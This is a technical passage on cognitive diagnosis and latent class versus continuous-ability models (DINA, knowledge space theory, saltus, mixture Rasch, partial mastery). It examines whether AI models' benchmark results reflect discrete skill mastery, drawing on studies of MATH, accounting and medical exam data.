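$$\eta_{mi}=\prod_{k=1}^{K}\alpha_{mk}^{\,q_{ik}}$$

is 1 if the respondent is ready and 0 otherwise. A skill that the item doesn't require contributes a factor of 1, so it has no effect. A required skill contributes $\alpha_{mk}$, so one missing skill makes the whole product 0.

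The "noisy" part allows for mistakes and lucky answers:

$$P(X_{mi}=1)=\begin{cases}c_i & \text{if }\eta_{mi}=1,\\ g_i & \text{if }\eta_{mi}=0.\end{cases}$$

Here $c_i$ is the probability of success given mastery of all the required skills, so the chance of a slip is $1-c_i$, and $g_i$ is the guessing probability. If skills were all-or-nothing and the Q-matrix were perfect, we would expect $c_i$ to be close to 1 and, on questions that are hard to guess, $g_i$ to be close to 0.

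Other cognitive diagnosis models use different rules. *Language Bottleneck Models for Qualitative Knowledge State Modeling* (2025) explains that in the DINO model, any one of the relevant skills is enough, which suits problems with several alternative methods. The generalized DINA model gives each combination of the relevant skills its own chance of success, so having two skills out of three can help.

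### Two skills, four profiles, three items

Take two skills, algebra and geometry. Item 1 requires algebra, item 2 requires geometry and item 3 requires both, so the rows of the Q-matrix are (1, 0), (0, 1) and (1, 1). Suppose that on every item the chance of success is 0.9 with mastery and 0.2 without.

| Skills mastered | Item 1 | Item 2 | Item 3 | Expected total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.6 |
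| Algebra only | 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 1.3 |
| Geometry only | 0.2 | 0.9 | 0.2 | 1.3 |
| Both | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 2.7 |

The two middle profiles have the same expected total, so a Rasch analysis, which estimates ability from the total alone, could not separate them. Discrete skills can also produce uneven growth. In the table, the first skill acquired adds 0.7 to the expected total, while the second adds 1.4 because it also unlocks item 3.

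Suppose an AI model solves only item 1. That pattern has probability 0.9 × 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.576 under "algebra only", 0.128 under "neither", 0.016 under "geometry only" and 0.009 under "both". If the four profiles are equally common, the probability that the AI model has mastered only algebra is 0.79. Adding the small probability that it has mastered both skills gives a *mastery probability* of 0.80 for algebra. The mastery probability for geometry is 0.03.

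Suppose an AI model solves items 1 and 2 but fails item 3. The probability that it has both skills and slipped on item 3 is only 0.20. More likely, with probability 0.72, it has exactly one of the skills and guessed the other item correctly, but the data don't show which skill it has. A usable test therefore needs several items per skill.

Each additional skill doubles the number of profiles, because every existing profile splits into one with the new skill and one without it. So $K$ skills give $2^K$ classes: 4 for two skills, 1,024 for ten and about 268 million for 28. With 268 million classes, an unrestricted latent class model would need a separate success probability for every item in every class, or 242 billion for a test of 903 items. The DINA model needs two probabilities per item, or 1,806 in total. But an analyst still has to work out which of the 268 million profiles each AI model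 has.

### How prerequisites rule out profiles

If some skills are prerequisites for others, most profiles cannot occur. Doignon and Falmagne founded a theory on this idea in 1985 and review it in *Knowledge Spaces and Learning Spaces* (2015). The theory's units are types of problem, such as solving a quadratic equation with integer coefficients, and a *knowledge state* is the set of types that a learner has mastered.

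One of their examples uses ten types of beginning algebra problem. These have 1,024 possible subsets, but only 34 are feasible states. Solving an advanced word problem with a system of linear equations, for instance, presupposes all nine other types. Graphing integer functions presupposes four: plotting points, adding integers, finding equivalent fractions and multiplying a decimal by a whole number.

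One version of the theory assumes that learners can always progress by mastering one type at a time, and that knowing more never prevents them from learning something new. Growth is then a path through the feasible states, and the theory predicts which steps are possible next. For example, a student who has mastered only graphing integer functions and its four prerequisites is ready to learn three of the remaining five types. Doignon and Falmagne report that students using ALEKS, teaching software based on the theory, learn a type with probability 0.93 when the software classifies them as ready for it. This result partly supports using mastery states for forecasting, though the theory predicts the order in which skills arrive and not their timing.

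Ruling out states also makes testing faster. *Learning Sequences* (2008) explains that if every question roughly halves the number of remaining states, the number of questions needed is about the base-two logarithm of the number of states. For 34 states, this is about five questions instead of ten. The full beginning algebra course has around 650 types of problem and many millions of feasible states, but an assessment takes only 25 to 35 questions.

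Doignon and Falmagne developed the theory because they were dissatisfied with numerical scores. They thought it debatable whether competence can be measured at all, and they considered standardized tests far too coarse. The American SAT, for example, sorts students into 61 possible scores, from 200 to 800 in steps of ten. A latent trait model can avoid this coarseness by using a continuous scale. The more serious problem is that a single scale can only place one learner above, below or level with another, even when each knows something the other doesn't.

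It is unclear how much of this applies to AI models. The prerequisites in ALEKS describe human students, and *Learning Sequences* predicts that typical knowledge states will differ even between countries with different school systems. An AI model trained on elementary and advanced texts together may not learn skills in the order schools teach them. Researchers would have to estimate the prerequisites for AI models from the models' own answers, which only makes sense if training builds skills as separate units.

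The multiple-choice format of many AI benchmarks is another obstacle. Like the DINA model, the theory allows for careless errors and lucky guesses, but Doignon and Falmagne warn that frequent lucky guesses make an assessment practically useless. ALEKS therefore rarely uses multiple-choice questions.

### Who writes the Q-matrix?

A cognitive diagnosis depends on the accuracy of its Q-matrix. A single superfluous 1 in the matrix marks an irrelevant skill as required, so the DINA rule predicts that every AI model without that skill will fail the item. Tamboli, Maddala and Minhaj (2026), in *Curriculum Brain*, attribute the limited practical use of cognitive diagnosis to the labour of writing Q-matrices by hand. Experts also struggle to keep up with rapidly growing collections of items (*A Framework for Human-AI Q-Matrix Refinement*, 2026).

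Language models can do some of this work, with mixed results. Tamboli and colleagues describe a comparison on a 20-item reading test that already had a validated Q-matrix. The best AI-written matrix agreed with the validated one at a kappa of 0.63, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance agreement. That was higher than the kappa for any of the four human raters, but the other AI models did worse than the humans, and newer versions scored lower a year later.

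*Beyond Scores* (Zhang, Gong and colleagues, 2026) used a language model to label mathematics problems with 35 abilities. Experts reviewed the full list of abilities and a 10% sample of the labels. The study then estimated each ability on a continuous scale, as *SkillEval* (Arda, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) did for 100 skills. A Q-matrix therefore specifies which skills an item involves but does not determine whether an AI model's mastery of a skill is all-or-nothing or a matter of degree.

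### A fit to 2,765 AI models

Liu, Xu and Gu (2026), in *Scalable Text-Embedding-informed Cognitive Diagnosis of Large Language Models*, use mastery states in the strict sense. They fitted the DINA model to answers to the Level 5 problems, the hardest in the MATH collection of competition problems. The answers came from a public leaderboard with 4,491 AI models and 1,324 items. They removed every AI model and every item with an average score below 5%, which left 2,765 AI models and 903 items.

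They first drafted a Q-matrix from the text of the items. An embedding model turned each problem and its solution into a long list of numbers, with similar texts getting similar numbers. The researchers compressed each list to 20 numbers and grouped neighbouring items into 28 clusters of at least ten, penalising clusters that mixed the seven subject categories of MATH. Each cluster became a skill, so every item in this *reference matrix* requires exactly one skill. A language model proposed descriptions of the skills, such as "Triangle Inequality" or "Vector Operations", and the researchers checked them against frequent keywords.

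The reference matrix is only a starting assumption, or prior. Liu and colleagues assumed that each entry is correct with probability 0.9 and then looked for the mastery profiles $A$, Q-matrix $Q$ and item probabilities $c$ and $g$ that maximize

$$\ell(A,Q,c,g)+\log P(Q\mid Q^{(R)}),$$

where $\ell$ is the log-likelihood, which measures how well these values explain the answers, and $Q^{(R)}$ is the reference matrix. The prior is quite weak. It multiplies the odds for or against an entry by nine, so evidence stronger than nine to one overturns it, and each item has 2,765 answers to supply that evidence.

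The algorithm treats each AI model's profile as an unknown to estimate directly, which avoids summing over 268 million classes. It repeats four steps:

1. For each AI model and skill, it compares how well the AI model's answers fit with the skill and without it, and draws a 1 or a 0 with the corresponding probability.
2. For each item and skill, it compares how well all the answers to the item fit if the item does or doesn't require the skill, adds the prior, and again draws a 1 or a 0.
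3. For each item, it counts the AI models with and without all the required skills and the correct answers in each group, and blends these counts with those from earlier rounds.
4. It sets $c_i$ and $g_i$ to the shares of correct answers in the two groups.

One round takes about 77,000 draws for the profiles and 25,000 for the Q-matrix. The work grows in proportion to the number of skills, even though each added skill doubles the number of possible profiles.

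Liu and colleagues tested the algorithm on simulated data with known profiles. They varied the numbers of respondents, items and skills, the strength of the prior, and the gap in success rates between respondents with and without mastery. The table gives results for 30 skills and 3,000 respondents.

| Success with / without mastery | Items | Single skills classified correctly | Whole profiles correct |
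|---|---|---|---|
| 80% / 20% | 1,000 | 99.9% | 97.8% |
| 70% / 30% | 1,000 | 98.2% | 61.0% |
| 70% / 30% | 2,000 | 99.8% | 94.0% |

The algorithm also recovered the Q-matrix almost perfectly in all three cases, although about 5% of the entries in the reference matrix were wrong. The DINA model generated the data, so the simulations show that the algorithm can find mastery states where they exist, but they don't test whether AI models have them.

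Liu and colleagues also cite a theorem that guarantees accurate estimates as the data grow. One of its conditions is that every possible profile occurs among the respondents, which is impossible here because there are 268 million profiles and only 2,765 AI models. This may not matter much in practice, because the simulations with 30 skills violated the same condition and recovery was still good.

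### Changes to the Q-matrix

Fitting the real answers changed the Q-matrix, often sensibly. One problem, about the shortest distance from the origin to a parabola, was first assigned to "Range of Functions" based on its text. The fit added "Solve Equations", which the solution does require. Another problem is about two quadratic equations with a common root, and its solution uses the equation $r^3=1$. Based on which AI models could solve this problem, the fit moved it from a skill involving complex numbers to equation solving and the range of functions.

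Other changes are hard to defend. A problem asking for the sum of the odd integers between 500 and 700 gained the label "Game Theory with Integers", an addition that Liu and colleagues call noise in their appendix. Taken literally, the fitted model implies that an AI model that hasn't mastered game theory lacks a skill it needs to sum an arithmetic series.

### Profiles of AI model families

Liu and colleagues averaged mastery probabilities within each family of AI models. Alibaba's Qwen models had high averages on nearly all 28 skills, typically between 0.55 and 0.75. DeepSeek's averages were less even, at 0.58 for common divisors and multiples but only 0.20 for vector operations. Averages for Gemma, LLaMA, Phi, Yi, Mistral and Mixtral mostly fell between 0.25 and 0.45.

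Newer generations usually had higher mastery than older ones. Meta's LLaMA was the exception, with LLaMA-2 ahead of the LLaMA-3 versions. Their plain scores were in the same order, with LLaMA-2 at 28.5% and the LLaMA-3 versions between 12% and 16%. Removing AI models that scored below 5% may have contributed to this reversal, since it leaves only the best members of a weak family.

A family average of 0.35 is also ambiguous. It could mean that 35% of the family's members have the skill, or that the algorithm assigns every member an intermediate probability of having it. The difference matters to anyone choosing an AI model.

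### Does "mastered" mean mastered?

AI models that have all the skills an item requires, according to the fit, answer it correctly only 53% of the time on average, while those missing at least one skill succeed 15% of the time. A 53% success rate is well below what people ordinarily mean by mastery.

The algorithm can classify AI models even when success rates are low. The reference matrix has about 32 items per skill. At the average success rates, an AI model that has the skill would solve about 17 of the 32, and one without it about 5, so the algorithm would rarely confuse the two by chance. But the classification is little help to users who want to predict whether an AI model will solve a particular problem, since even a model with the skill has only a roughly even chance.

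The 15% success rate is equally hard to explain on the discrete view. MATH problems require a written answer, and Doignon and Falmagne note that lucky guesses are rare or absent when learners must produce the answer. If AI models that supposedly lack a required skill still solve 15% of such problems, then presumably either they have part of the skill or the Q-matrix lists the wrong skills for those problems.

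Removing the weakest AI models conceals a related problem. Liu and colleagues reasonably dropped 1,726 of the original 4,491 (38%) because AI models with so few correct answers provide little diagnostic information. An AI model that scored below 5% across all 1,324 items could have scored at most about 7% on the 903 that remained, but the fitted model predicts an average of 15% even for an AI model with no skills. It therefore has no profile for AI models this weak, and including them would have required lower guessing probabilities or produced a visibly poor fit.

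Two features of the results look more like a continuous ability. AI models classed as having the required skills slipped more often on items with low average scores, so items differ in difficulty even for AI models that have mastered the skills. Liu and colleagues also based their comparisons on mastery probabilities instead of the estimated ones and zeros, because the probabilities are continuous and give more stable results. An AI model's average mastery probability has a rank correlation of 0.96 with its plain accuracy, so the 28 skills add very little to a percentage score for ranking AI models.

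Defenders of discrete states can reasonably reply that these problems are among the hardest in MATH, with an average score of 26% even after the filtering. A person who has thoroughly learned complex numbers will still fail many competition problems about them, because the problems also demand ingenuity and long, error-free calculations. The skill labels are coarse as well. "Solve Equations" covers many distinct techniques, and an AI model may have mastered some completely and others not at all. Grouping them under one label would produce a success rate near 50% even if every technique were all-or-nothing.

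If this reply is right, finer skill labels should push success rates towards 100% for models that have mastered a skill and towards zero for those that haven't. This prediction has to be tested on new items, because if researchers keep splitting skills until each item has its own, the profile just copies the table of right and wrong answers and fits it perfectly. Knowledge space theory already uses units as fine as single types of problem, but each type is tested with fresh examples, and prerequisites keep the number of states manageable.

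The strong correlation with accuracy is also a weaker objection than it looks, because two AI models can have the same average mastery but different profiles, and the discrete view is meant to provide those profiles. Showing that the profiles are valuable would require using them to predict AI models' results on new items more accurately than overall ability does. Liu and colleagues did not report such a comparison.

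### Expert-written skill lists in finance and medicine

Better labels might come from experts. Kuang and colleagues, for example, took 70 concepts from the syllabus of China's certified public accountant exam. Three annotators, an undergraduate, a master's student and an associate professor of finance, wrote three questions for each concept, 210 in total, and checked one another's questions and labels. Agreement was very high, with a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.94 out of a possible 1. Each of the 30 AI models then answered every question ten times.

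Kuang and colleagues describe cognitive diagnosis in terms of binary mastery, but they estimated continuous proficiencies. Their method, matrix co-factorization, represents the AI models, questions and concepts by a small number of shared hidden dimensions and uses these to calculate each AI model's proficiency on each concept. They counted a concept as mastered if the model's proficiency exceeded 0.9. The mastery states therefore come from a cut-off that the researchers chose, and whether 0.9 is sensible depends on the consequences of a wrong decision.

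The number of mastered concepts can differ sharply from the overall score.

| AI model | Concepts mastered (of 70) | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| GLM-4 | 40 | 63% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 39 | 77% |
| Doubao-1.5-Pro-256k | 34 | 84% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 33 | 84% |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 11 | 57% |

GLM-4 mastered the most concepts despite getting 37% of its answers wrong, possibly because its errors were concentrated. If mastering a concept meant getting all three of its questions right, GLM-4 would have solved all 120 questions in its 40 mastered concepts and only about 12 of the other 90. Doubao would have solved about 69% of the questions in the concepts it had not mastered. On this rough calculation, GLM-4's knowledge looks close to all-or-nothing, while Doubao's has many partial gaps. With only three questions per concept, though, one unlucky question can determine whether a concept counts as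 mastered.

As a check, Kuang and colleagues examined two concepts that their method had classified as unmastered by Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The model had answered all six relevant questions incorrectly, and four of five independent experts assigned every question to the same concept as the original annotators. This supports the labels but is weaker evidence for the diagnosis, which the method had derived from those same six wrong answers.

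Zheng and colleagues report which skills each AI model has and has not mastered. They tested 41 models on 2,809 multiple-choice questions from a Chinese bank of medical exam items, which experts had labelled with 22 specialties. Their method calculates an ideal pattern of answers for each possible profile of mastered skills, then assigns each model the profile whose pattern is closest to its actual answers. It is more flexible than the DINA rule because the ideal answers can fall between those for "all skills required" and those for "one skill is enough".

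The resulting profiles are almost identical. Of the 41 AI models, 35 mastered 20 specialties, and the other six mastered between 17 and 19. No model mastered liver disorders or the category covering electrocardiograms, hypertension and lipids, even though the top scorer, OpenAI's o1, answered 91% of all questions correctly. Every model mastered cardiology, including Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct, a tiny model with one of the lowest total scores. A hospital relying on these profiles would therefore have no reason to prefer o1 for its cardiology department.

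## Statistical models that combine states and continuous ability

An analyst can combine mastery states and continuous ability in one statistical model. An AI model could belong to one of a few classes and still be more able than others in its class, or it could become more likely to have an all-or-nothing skill as its general ability rises. In 2010 Katherine Masyn and colleagues arranged statistical models along a *dimensional–categorical spectrum*, with latent trait models at one end, latent class models at the other and hybrids in between.

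*A conceptual and psychometric framework for distinguishing categories and dimensions* (De Boeck, Wilson and Acton, 2005) classifies statistical models by two separate properties, whether members vary within each group and how the groups differ from each other. Groups are category-like if their members are alike and the groups differ in kind, and dimension-like if their members vary and the groups differ only in amount. Hybrids are possible, and being category-like is a matter of degree.

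One formula covers much of the spectrum. Suppose AI model $m$ belongs to class $g$, in which abilities have mean $\mu_g$ and standard deviation $s_g$. Its chance of solving item $i$ is

$$P(X_{mi}=1)=\sigma(\theta_m-b_{ig}),\qquad \theta_m\sim N(\mu_g,s_g^2).$$

This is the Rasch formula, except that the difficulty $b_{ig}$ can depend on the class. Setting $s_g$ to zero makes all members of a class equally able. When difficulties vary between classes, the classes differ in kind, since an item can be easy for one and hard for another.

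| Statistical model | Classes | Abilities within a class | Item difficulties |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rasch | One | Vary | One set |
| Located latent classes | Several | Identical | Same for every class |
| Saltus | Several | Vary | Same, apart from shifts for whole groups of items |
| Mixture Rasch | Several | Vary | Separate for each class |
| Ordinary latent classes | Several | Identical | Separate for each class |

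### Located latent classes

Located latent classes are a few points on one ability scale. With three classes at −2, 0 and 2, an item of difficulty 1 has success rates of 5%, 27% and 73%, and an item of difficulty −1 has rates of 27%, 73% and 95%. A higher class does better on every item. For AI, this would mean that capability comes in levels, perhaps one for each major change in training methods, and that two AI models on the same level would differ in score only by chance.

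Bacci and Bartolucci (2012), in *A multidimensional latent class Rasch model*, note that Rasch theory does not require a continuous trait. They analysed questionnaires from 203 cancer patients and used classes partly because doctors would give everyone in a class the same treatment. Similarly, an AI developer with three sets of safeguards could apply the same set to every model in a class. Bacci and Bartolucci's model gives each class a position on several traits, so the classes don't have to be ranked in a single order. For example, one class of AI models could be better at mathematics and another at coding.

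Located classes may also be a convenient approximation to a continuum. Analysts sometimes use them to avoid assuming a shape for the ability distribution, and the fit stops improving beyond a certain number of classes. Even software for continuous traits often calculates at only a handful of points. Gollini and Murphy (2013), in *Mixture of Latent Trait Analyzers for Model-Based Clustering of Categorical Data*, used six points in one fit of a continuous trait to 16 yes-or-no items from 21,574 people.

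### Mixture Rasch models

In a mixture Rasch model, which Rost introduced in 1990, ability varies within each class and each class has its own item difficulties. Suppose coding tasks have difficulty 0 and visual tasks difficulty 2 for one class of AI models, and these difficulties are swapped for a second class. With an ability of 1, a member of the first class solves 73% of the coding tasks and 27% of the visual ones, and a member of the second class solves 27% and 73%. On a test with equal numbers of each, their totals are the same. A member of the first class with an ability of 2 solves 88% of the coding tasks and 50% of the visual ones.

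Burnham's "Claudiness", the combination of strong coding with weak vision and mathematics, could be a class in a mixture Rasch model, where each AI model would either belong to the class or not. Burnham instead treated it as a second continuous dimension, on which an AI model can be slightly or very Claude-like.

Gollini and Murphy also let the item slopes differ between classes. Their combined model fitted data from the US National Long Term Care Survey and votes in the US Congress much better than models with only classes or only traits. Congress is an intuitive example because members belong to parties but differ in how loyal they are.

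### Saltus

Mark Wilson published the saltus model (Latin for "leap") in 1989 to describe development in stages, such as those Jean Piaget proposed for children's thinking. Mislevy and Wilson (1996) explain in *Marginal Maximum Likelihood Estimation for a Psychometric Model of Discontinuous Development* that standard item response theory can handle learning only if the expected gains are smooth and, on a suitable scale, equal for all items. But a child who grasps a new principle may improve greatly on problems that involve it and hardly at all on others.

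The analyst first sorts the items into groups that a new stage should affect differently. For a respondent in stage $h$ and an item in group $k$, the chance of success is

$$P(X_{mi}=1)=\sigma(\theta_m-b_i+\tau_{hk}),$$

where $\tau_{hk}$ is the shift that stage $h$ brings to every item in group $k$. A shift of 2 makes each item in the group two units easier, so the items keep their order of difficulty within the group. The shifts are zero in the first stage, and at least one group of items has no shift in any stage.

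*The Saltus Model* (2004), a short account written with Wilson's help, describes abilities within each stage as normally distributed, with a separate mean and spread for each stage. The fitting algorithm estimates these distributions, the share of respondents in each stage, the difficulties and the shifts. It repeatedly holds some of these quantities fixed while improving the others, until the estimates settle. It also estimates each respondent's probability of being in each stage.

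Suppose a test of AI models has ten short tasks of difficulty 0 and ten long tasks of difficulty 3. In stage 2, an AI model can notice and correct its own mistakes partway through a task, which makes every long task 2.5 units easier. Short tasks leave little room for such corrections, so their difficulty stays the same. Between two checkpoints, an AI model's ability rises from 0.9 to 1.0.

| Checkpoint | Ability | Short tasks solved | Long tasks solved |
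|---|---|---|---|
| First, in stage 1 | 0.9 | 71% | 11% |
| Second, if still in stage 1 | 1.0 | 73% | 12% |
| Second, if now in stage 2 | 1.0 | 73% | 62% |

The gain in ability adds one or two percentage points to the AI model's success rate, and the new stage adds 50 points on the long tasks. The expected total rises from 8.2 tasks to 13.5. A Rasch analysis with the original difficulties would attribute the whole rise to ability and raise the ability estimate from 0.9 to about 2.7. At that ability, the AI model should solve about 9.4 short tasks and 4.2 long ones, but it solves about 7.3 and 6.2. The mix of short and long tasks solved is therefore evidence of the leap that the total alone doesn't provide.

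A few answers can be informative about the stage. Suppose we know from the short tasks that the AI model's ability is about 1, and it solves two of the first three long tasks. That result has probability 0.44 in stage 2 and 0.04 in stage 1. If both stages were equally likely beforehand, the probability of stage 2 is now 0.92.

A shift can also be negative. *The Saltus Model* includes an unusual example from Wilson and Draney in which four items are harder for the more able class, because greater knowledge leads its members to use a wrong strategy. Similarly, an AI model that has learned to look for trick questions might begin to fail straightforward ones. Neither the Rasch model nor located latent classes allow such reversals.

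Saltus needs fewer parameters than a mixture Rasch model. With two stages and 100 items in two groups, it needs 100 difficulties and one shift, whereas the mixture model needs 200 difficulties. But the analyst must know in advance which items belong together, as with a Q-matrix, and must assume that a new stage helps equally on every item in a group. Long tasks in software and in biology would need separate groups if self-correction helped more in one field than in the other.

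Test results can show stages and still fit a common scale. *The functional and developmental organization of cognitive developmental sequences* describes a reasoning test that 629 adolescents took. Saltus and cluster analysis showed five stage-like levels, and the Rasch model also gave a reliable scale that worked for boys and girls and for both types of school. If AI models develop like this, a single index could track their progress fairly well but fail to show when they become able to do a whole group of tasks.

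### Higher-order diagnosis

Higher-order diagnosis models keep all-or-nothing skills but make them depend on a continuous general ability. The chance that AI model $m$ has mastered skill $k$ is

$$P(\alpha_{mk}=1)=\sigma\big(a_k(\theta_m-b_k)\big),$$

where $b_k$ is the difficulty of the skill and $a_k$ is how sharply mastery depends on general ability. The skills then determine the answers in the usual way, for example by the DINA rule that an item requires all its skills at once.

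Suppose algebra has difficulty 0, geometry has difficulty 1 and both slopes are 1. Among AI models with a general ability of 1, 73% have mastered algebra, 50% geometry and 37% both. At an ability of 3, the figures are 95%, 88% and 84%. General ability can rise smoothly across AI models while each skill is either present or absent.

This structure would explain why Liu and colleagues found a rank correlation of 0.96 between average mastery and plain accuracy. It also makes the number of profiles manageable. With 28 skills, an unrestricted analysis needs a share for each of 268 million profiles, but a higher-order model derives all those shares from 28 difficulties and 28 slopes. However, it assumes that skills are unrelated once general ability is known, and a direct prerequisite between two skills would violate that assumption.

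### Graded mastery

Another option is to let mastery of a skill take any value from 0 to 1. Shang, Erosheva and Xu (2022), in *Partial-Mastery Cognitive Diagnosis Models*, give each respondent a score $d_{mk}$ for each skill. For every item, the respondent has the use of skill $k$ with probability $d_{mk}$. Combined with the DINA rule, this gives

$$P(X_{mi}=1)=g_i+(c_i-g_i)\prod_{k=1}^{K} d_{mk}^{\,q_{ik}}.$$

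If the chance of success is 90% with the required skills and 20% without them, an AI model with scores of 0.8 for algebra and 0.5 for geometry has a 76% chance on an algebra item, 55% on a geometry item and 48% on an item that needs both. When all the scores are 0 or 1, the formula reduces to the ordinary DINA model.

Graded mastery and higher-order diagnosis predict different results on a test of 20 algebra items with no slips or lucky guesses. Under higher-order diagnosis, an AI model with a 50% chance of having mastered algebra solves either all 20 items or none. Under graded mastery, an AI model with a score of 0.5 solves about ten. A brief check would show whether a user could rely on the first AI model for algebra, but the user would have to verify every answer from the second.

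Shang and colleagues compared the two approaches on answers from 536 middle school students to 20 fraction problems involving eight skills. Graded mastery with the DINA rule fitted much better than the ordinary and higher-order models, even after a penalty for extra parameters. But the skills differed in how graded they were. The researchers converted mastery scores to an unbounded scale, on which a large variance means that most of the original scores are close to 0 or 1. In simulations with the DINA rule, the estimated variances were between 4 and 19 when mastery was all-or-nothing, and below 2 when it was graded. For the students, the variance was 69 for finding a common denominator but only 2.5 for reducing an answer to its simplest form. By this rough guide, the first skill was nearly all-or-nothing and the second was not. The skills of AI models could differ in the same way, in which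 case neither view would be right about every skill.

Allowing partial mastery also lowered the estimated slip rate on all 20 problems and the estimated guessing rate on 19. On one problem, the estimated success rate without mastery fell from 26% to 8%. Treating graded skills as either mastered or not therefore tends to overestimate slips and lucky guesses. This may partly explain why, in Liu and colleagues' analysis, AI models with all the required skills solved only 53% of the items, while those lacking a skill solved 15%. Fitting a statistical model with graded mastery to the same answers would be a good test of this explanation. But a score of 0.6 for a label as broad as "Solve Equations" could still mean complete mastery of 60% of the techniques.

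Zhang and colleagues estimated continuous abilities for 41 AI models. These abilities resemble graded mastery, although their scale has no upper or lower limit. The estimates predicted results on unseen items with an AUC of 0.80 to 0.89 within a benchmark and 0.77 to 0.86 across benchmarks. The AUC is the probability that a randomly chosen correct answer had a higher predicted chance of success than a randomly chosen wrong one, so 0.5 is no better than chance. Graded skill profiles can therefore help predict results, whether or not the skills are discrete at some finer level.

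### The cost of combining them

Combined models need more parameters than ordinary latent class models. For 100 items and two classes, an ordinary model has 201, and Gollini and Murphy's model with one trait and separate slopes has 401. Combined models also tend to have several competing solutions, so Bacci and Bartolucci advise running the fitting algorithm from different starting points. They warn that too many classes can make the parameters impossible to determine, however much data there is.

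Wu, Martinková and Erosheva (2026) proved in *Identifiability of Partial-Mastery Cognitive Diagnostic Models* that when mastery is graded and there are two or more skills, three single-skill items per skill are enough to narrow the parameters to a finite number of possibilities. For 28 skills, that means 84 such items. The proof assumes that the Q-matrix is known, whereas Liu and colleagues had to estimate theirs.

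Greater ability in a class can produce exactly the same results as easier items. Suppose one class of AI models has an average ability one unit above another's. Lowering that average by one unit and making every item one unit easier for the class leaves all the predicted results unchanged. *A Regularised Latent-Class Item Response Model* (Wallin and Huang, 2026) shows that the same ambiguity affects slopes. For AI models, greater ability could mean that the class is more capable, while easier items could mean that its training data contained the test.

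*Anchor items*, which the analyst assumes are equally difficult for all classes, resolve the ambiguity. The short tasks are the anchors in the saltus example, and new, unpublished questions could be used if contamination is a concern. Without known anchors, Wallin and Huang assume that most items work the same way in every class and penalise departures from this. Their method becomes unreliable if many items differ between classes, as they would if an entire benchmark had leaked.

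The classes may also be artefacts of a badly chosen response curve. Suppose all AI models lie on one continuum and guess among four options whenever they don't know an answer. An AI model three units below a hard item has a 5% chance of solving it under the Rasch formula, but its true chance is 29%, so the item looks about two units easier than it is. For an AI model two units above an item, guessing makes the item look only 0.3 units easier. A mixture Rasch analysis can fit this mismatch by adding a spurious class of weak AI models that appear unusually good at hard items.

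Results can also depend on the sample. *Heterogeneity of borderline personality disorder symptoms in help-seeking adolescents* describes two studies of the same disorder. The study of 700 adults at risk of mental illness favoured a single continuum, while the study of 362 adults from clinical and other settings favoured two classes with a continuous factor. An analysis of frontier AI models could likewise give different results from one that includes thousands of small models.

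*Differential Item Functioning* (2026) explains that a fitted mixture does not establish which process produced its classes, so Wallin and Huang treat classes as candidates that need outside validation. Validation should be easier for AI models than for people, because developers have records of how they trained the models. If a class consists almost entirely of AI models with reasoning training, it may well reflect a real change in how they solve problems. If it consists of AI models that score barely above chance on multiple-choice questions, it will probably disappear when the fitted curve allows for guessing.

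## Whether response data can tell states from continuous ability

Some discrete and continuous explanations predict identical test results, so no amount of data can distinguish them. Others make different predictions, but only about features of the data that many standard analyses ignore.

### Two classes can look like one factor

Factor analysis uses only the covariances between scores, which measure how strongly the scores rise and fall together. In 1994 Peter Molenaar and Alexander von Eye showed that classes and continuous factors can produce the same covariances.

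The simplest case has a strong class and a weak one. Let $C$ be 1 for an AI model in the strong class and 0 for one in the weak class, let $\pi$ be the share of strong models, and let $\delta_i$ be the gap between the average scores of the two classes on item $i$. Local independence makes the covariance between two items zero within each class, so all the covariance in the population comes from the gaps:

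$$\text{Cov}(X_i,X_j)=\delta_i\delta_j\,\text{Var}(C)=\pi(1-\pi)\,\delta_i\delta_j.$$

A single continuous factor with variance 1 gives the covariance $\lambda_i\lambda_j$, where $\lambda_i$ is the loading of item $i$. The two expressions are identical if $\lambda_i=\sqrt{\pi(1-\pi)}\,\delta_i$.

In the four-item example from the first section, half the AI models are strong and the gap between the classes is 0.5 on every item, so every covariance is 0.25 × 0.25, or 0.0625. One continuous factor with a loading of 0.25 on each item gives the same covariances. More generally, $K-1$ factors can reproduce the covariances that $K$ classes produce. Burnham's two components, general capability and "Claudiness", are therefore compatible with a population of three classes.

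### A few levels can replace a continuum

The full pattern of answers contains more information than the covariances, but even that isn't always enough. Suppose the Rasch model is correct and ability has some distribution $G$. The probability of a pattern of answers with $t$ right answers is then

$$P(x_1,\dots,x_I)=e^{-\sum_i x_i b_i}\,m_t,\qquad m_t=\int\frac{e^{t\theta}}{\prod_i\left(1+e^{\theta-b_i}\right)}\,dG(\theta).$$

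The distribution of ability affects the results only through the numbers $m_0$ to $m_I$, one for each possible total. Since the probabilities of all patterns add up to 1, only $I$ of these numbers are free to vary. A population with $C$ ability levels has $C$ positions and $C-1$ free shares, or $2C-1$ adjustable numbers. About $(I+1)/2$ levels are therefore enough to match any continuous distribution, a result Bruce Lindsay, Clifford Clogg and John Grego published in 1991.

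With three items, two ability levels can be enough to reproduce the data that continuous ability would produce. Suppose all three items have difficulty 0 and ability is normally distributed with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. Now suppose instead that there are two equally large classes with abilities of 0.89 and −0.89, whose members solve each item with probability 0.71 and 0.29 respectively. In both cases, 19% of AI models get all three items right, 31% get two, 31% get one and 19% get none. Each individual response pattern also has the same probability in both cases, so testing more AI models would not show which case is true.

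For a test of 903 items, an exact match could require 452 levels, though far fewer would come close. People who believe that AI capability comes in stages presumably have three or four in mind, and a model with so few levels makes distinctive predictions on a test this long. The result also applies only to classes located on a single scale. If an item can be easy for one class and hard for another, the classes can produce response patterns that no Rasch model can reproduce.

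### Comparing the fit

Where two statistical models are not equivalent, analysts usually compare them with an *information criterion*, which rewards fit and penalises complexity. A common choice is the Bayesian information criterion,

$$\text{BIC}=-2\ell+p\ln n,$$

where $\ell$ is the log-likelihood, $p$ the number of parameters and $n$ the number of respondents. The statistical model with the lowest value wins.

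Simulations can test how well model comparison works because the true structure is known. A 2006 study generated continuous scores from latent class models, factor models and combinations of the two, then fitted all of these models to each data set. Model selection criteria usually identified the correct model if the sample was large enough. They did so more than 95% of the time with 75 respondents per class when the classes were far apart, but closer classes required 200.

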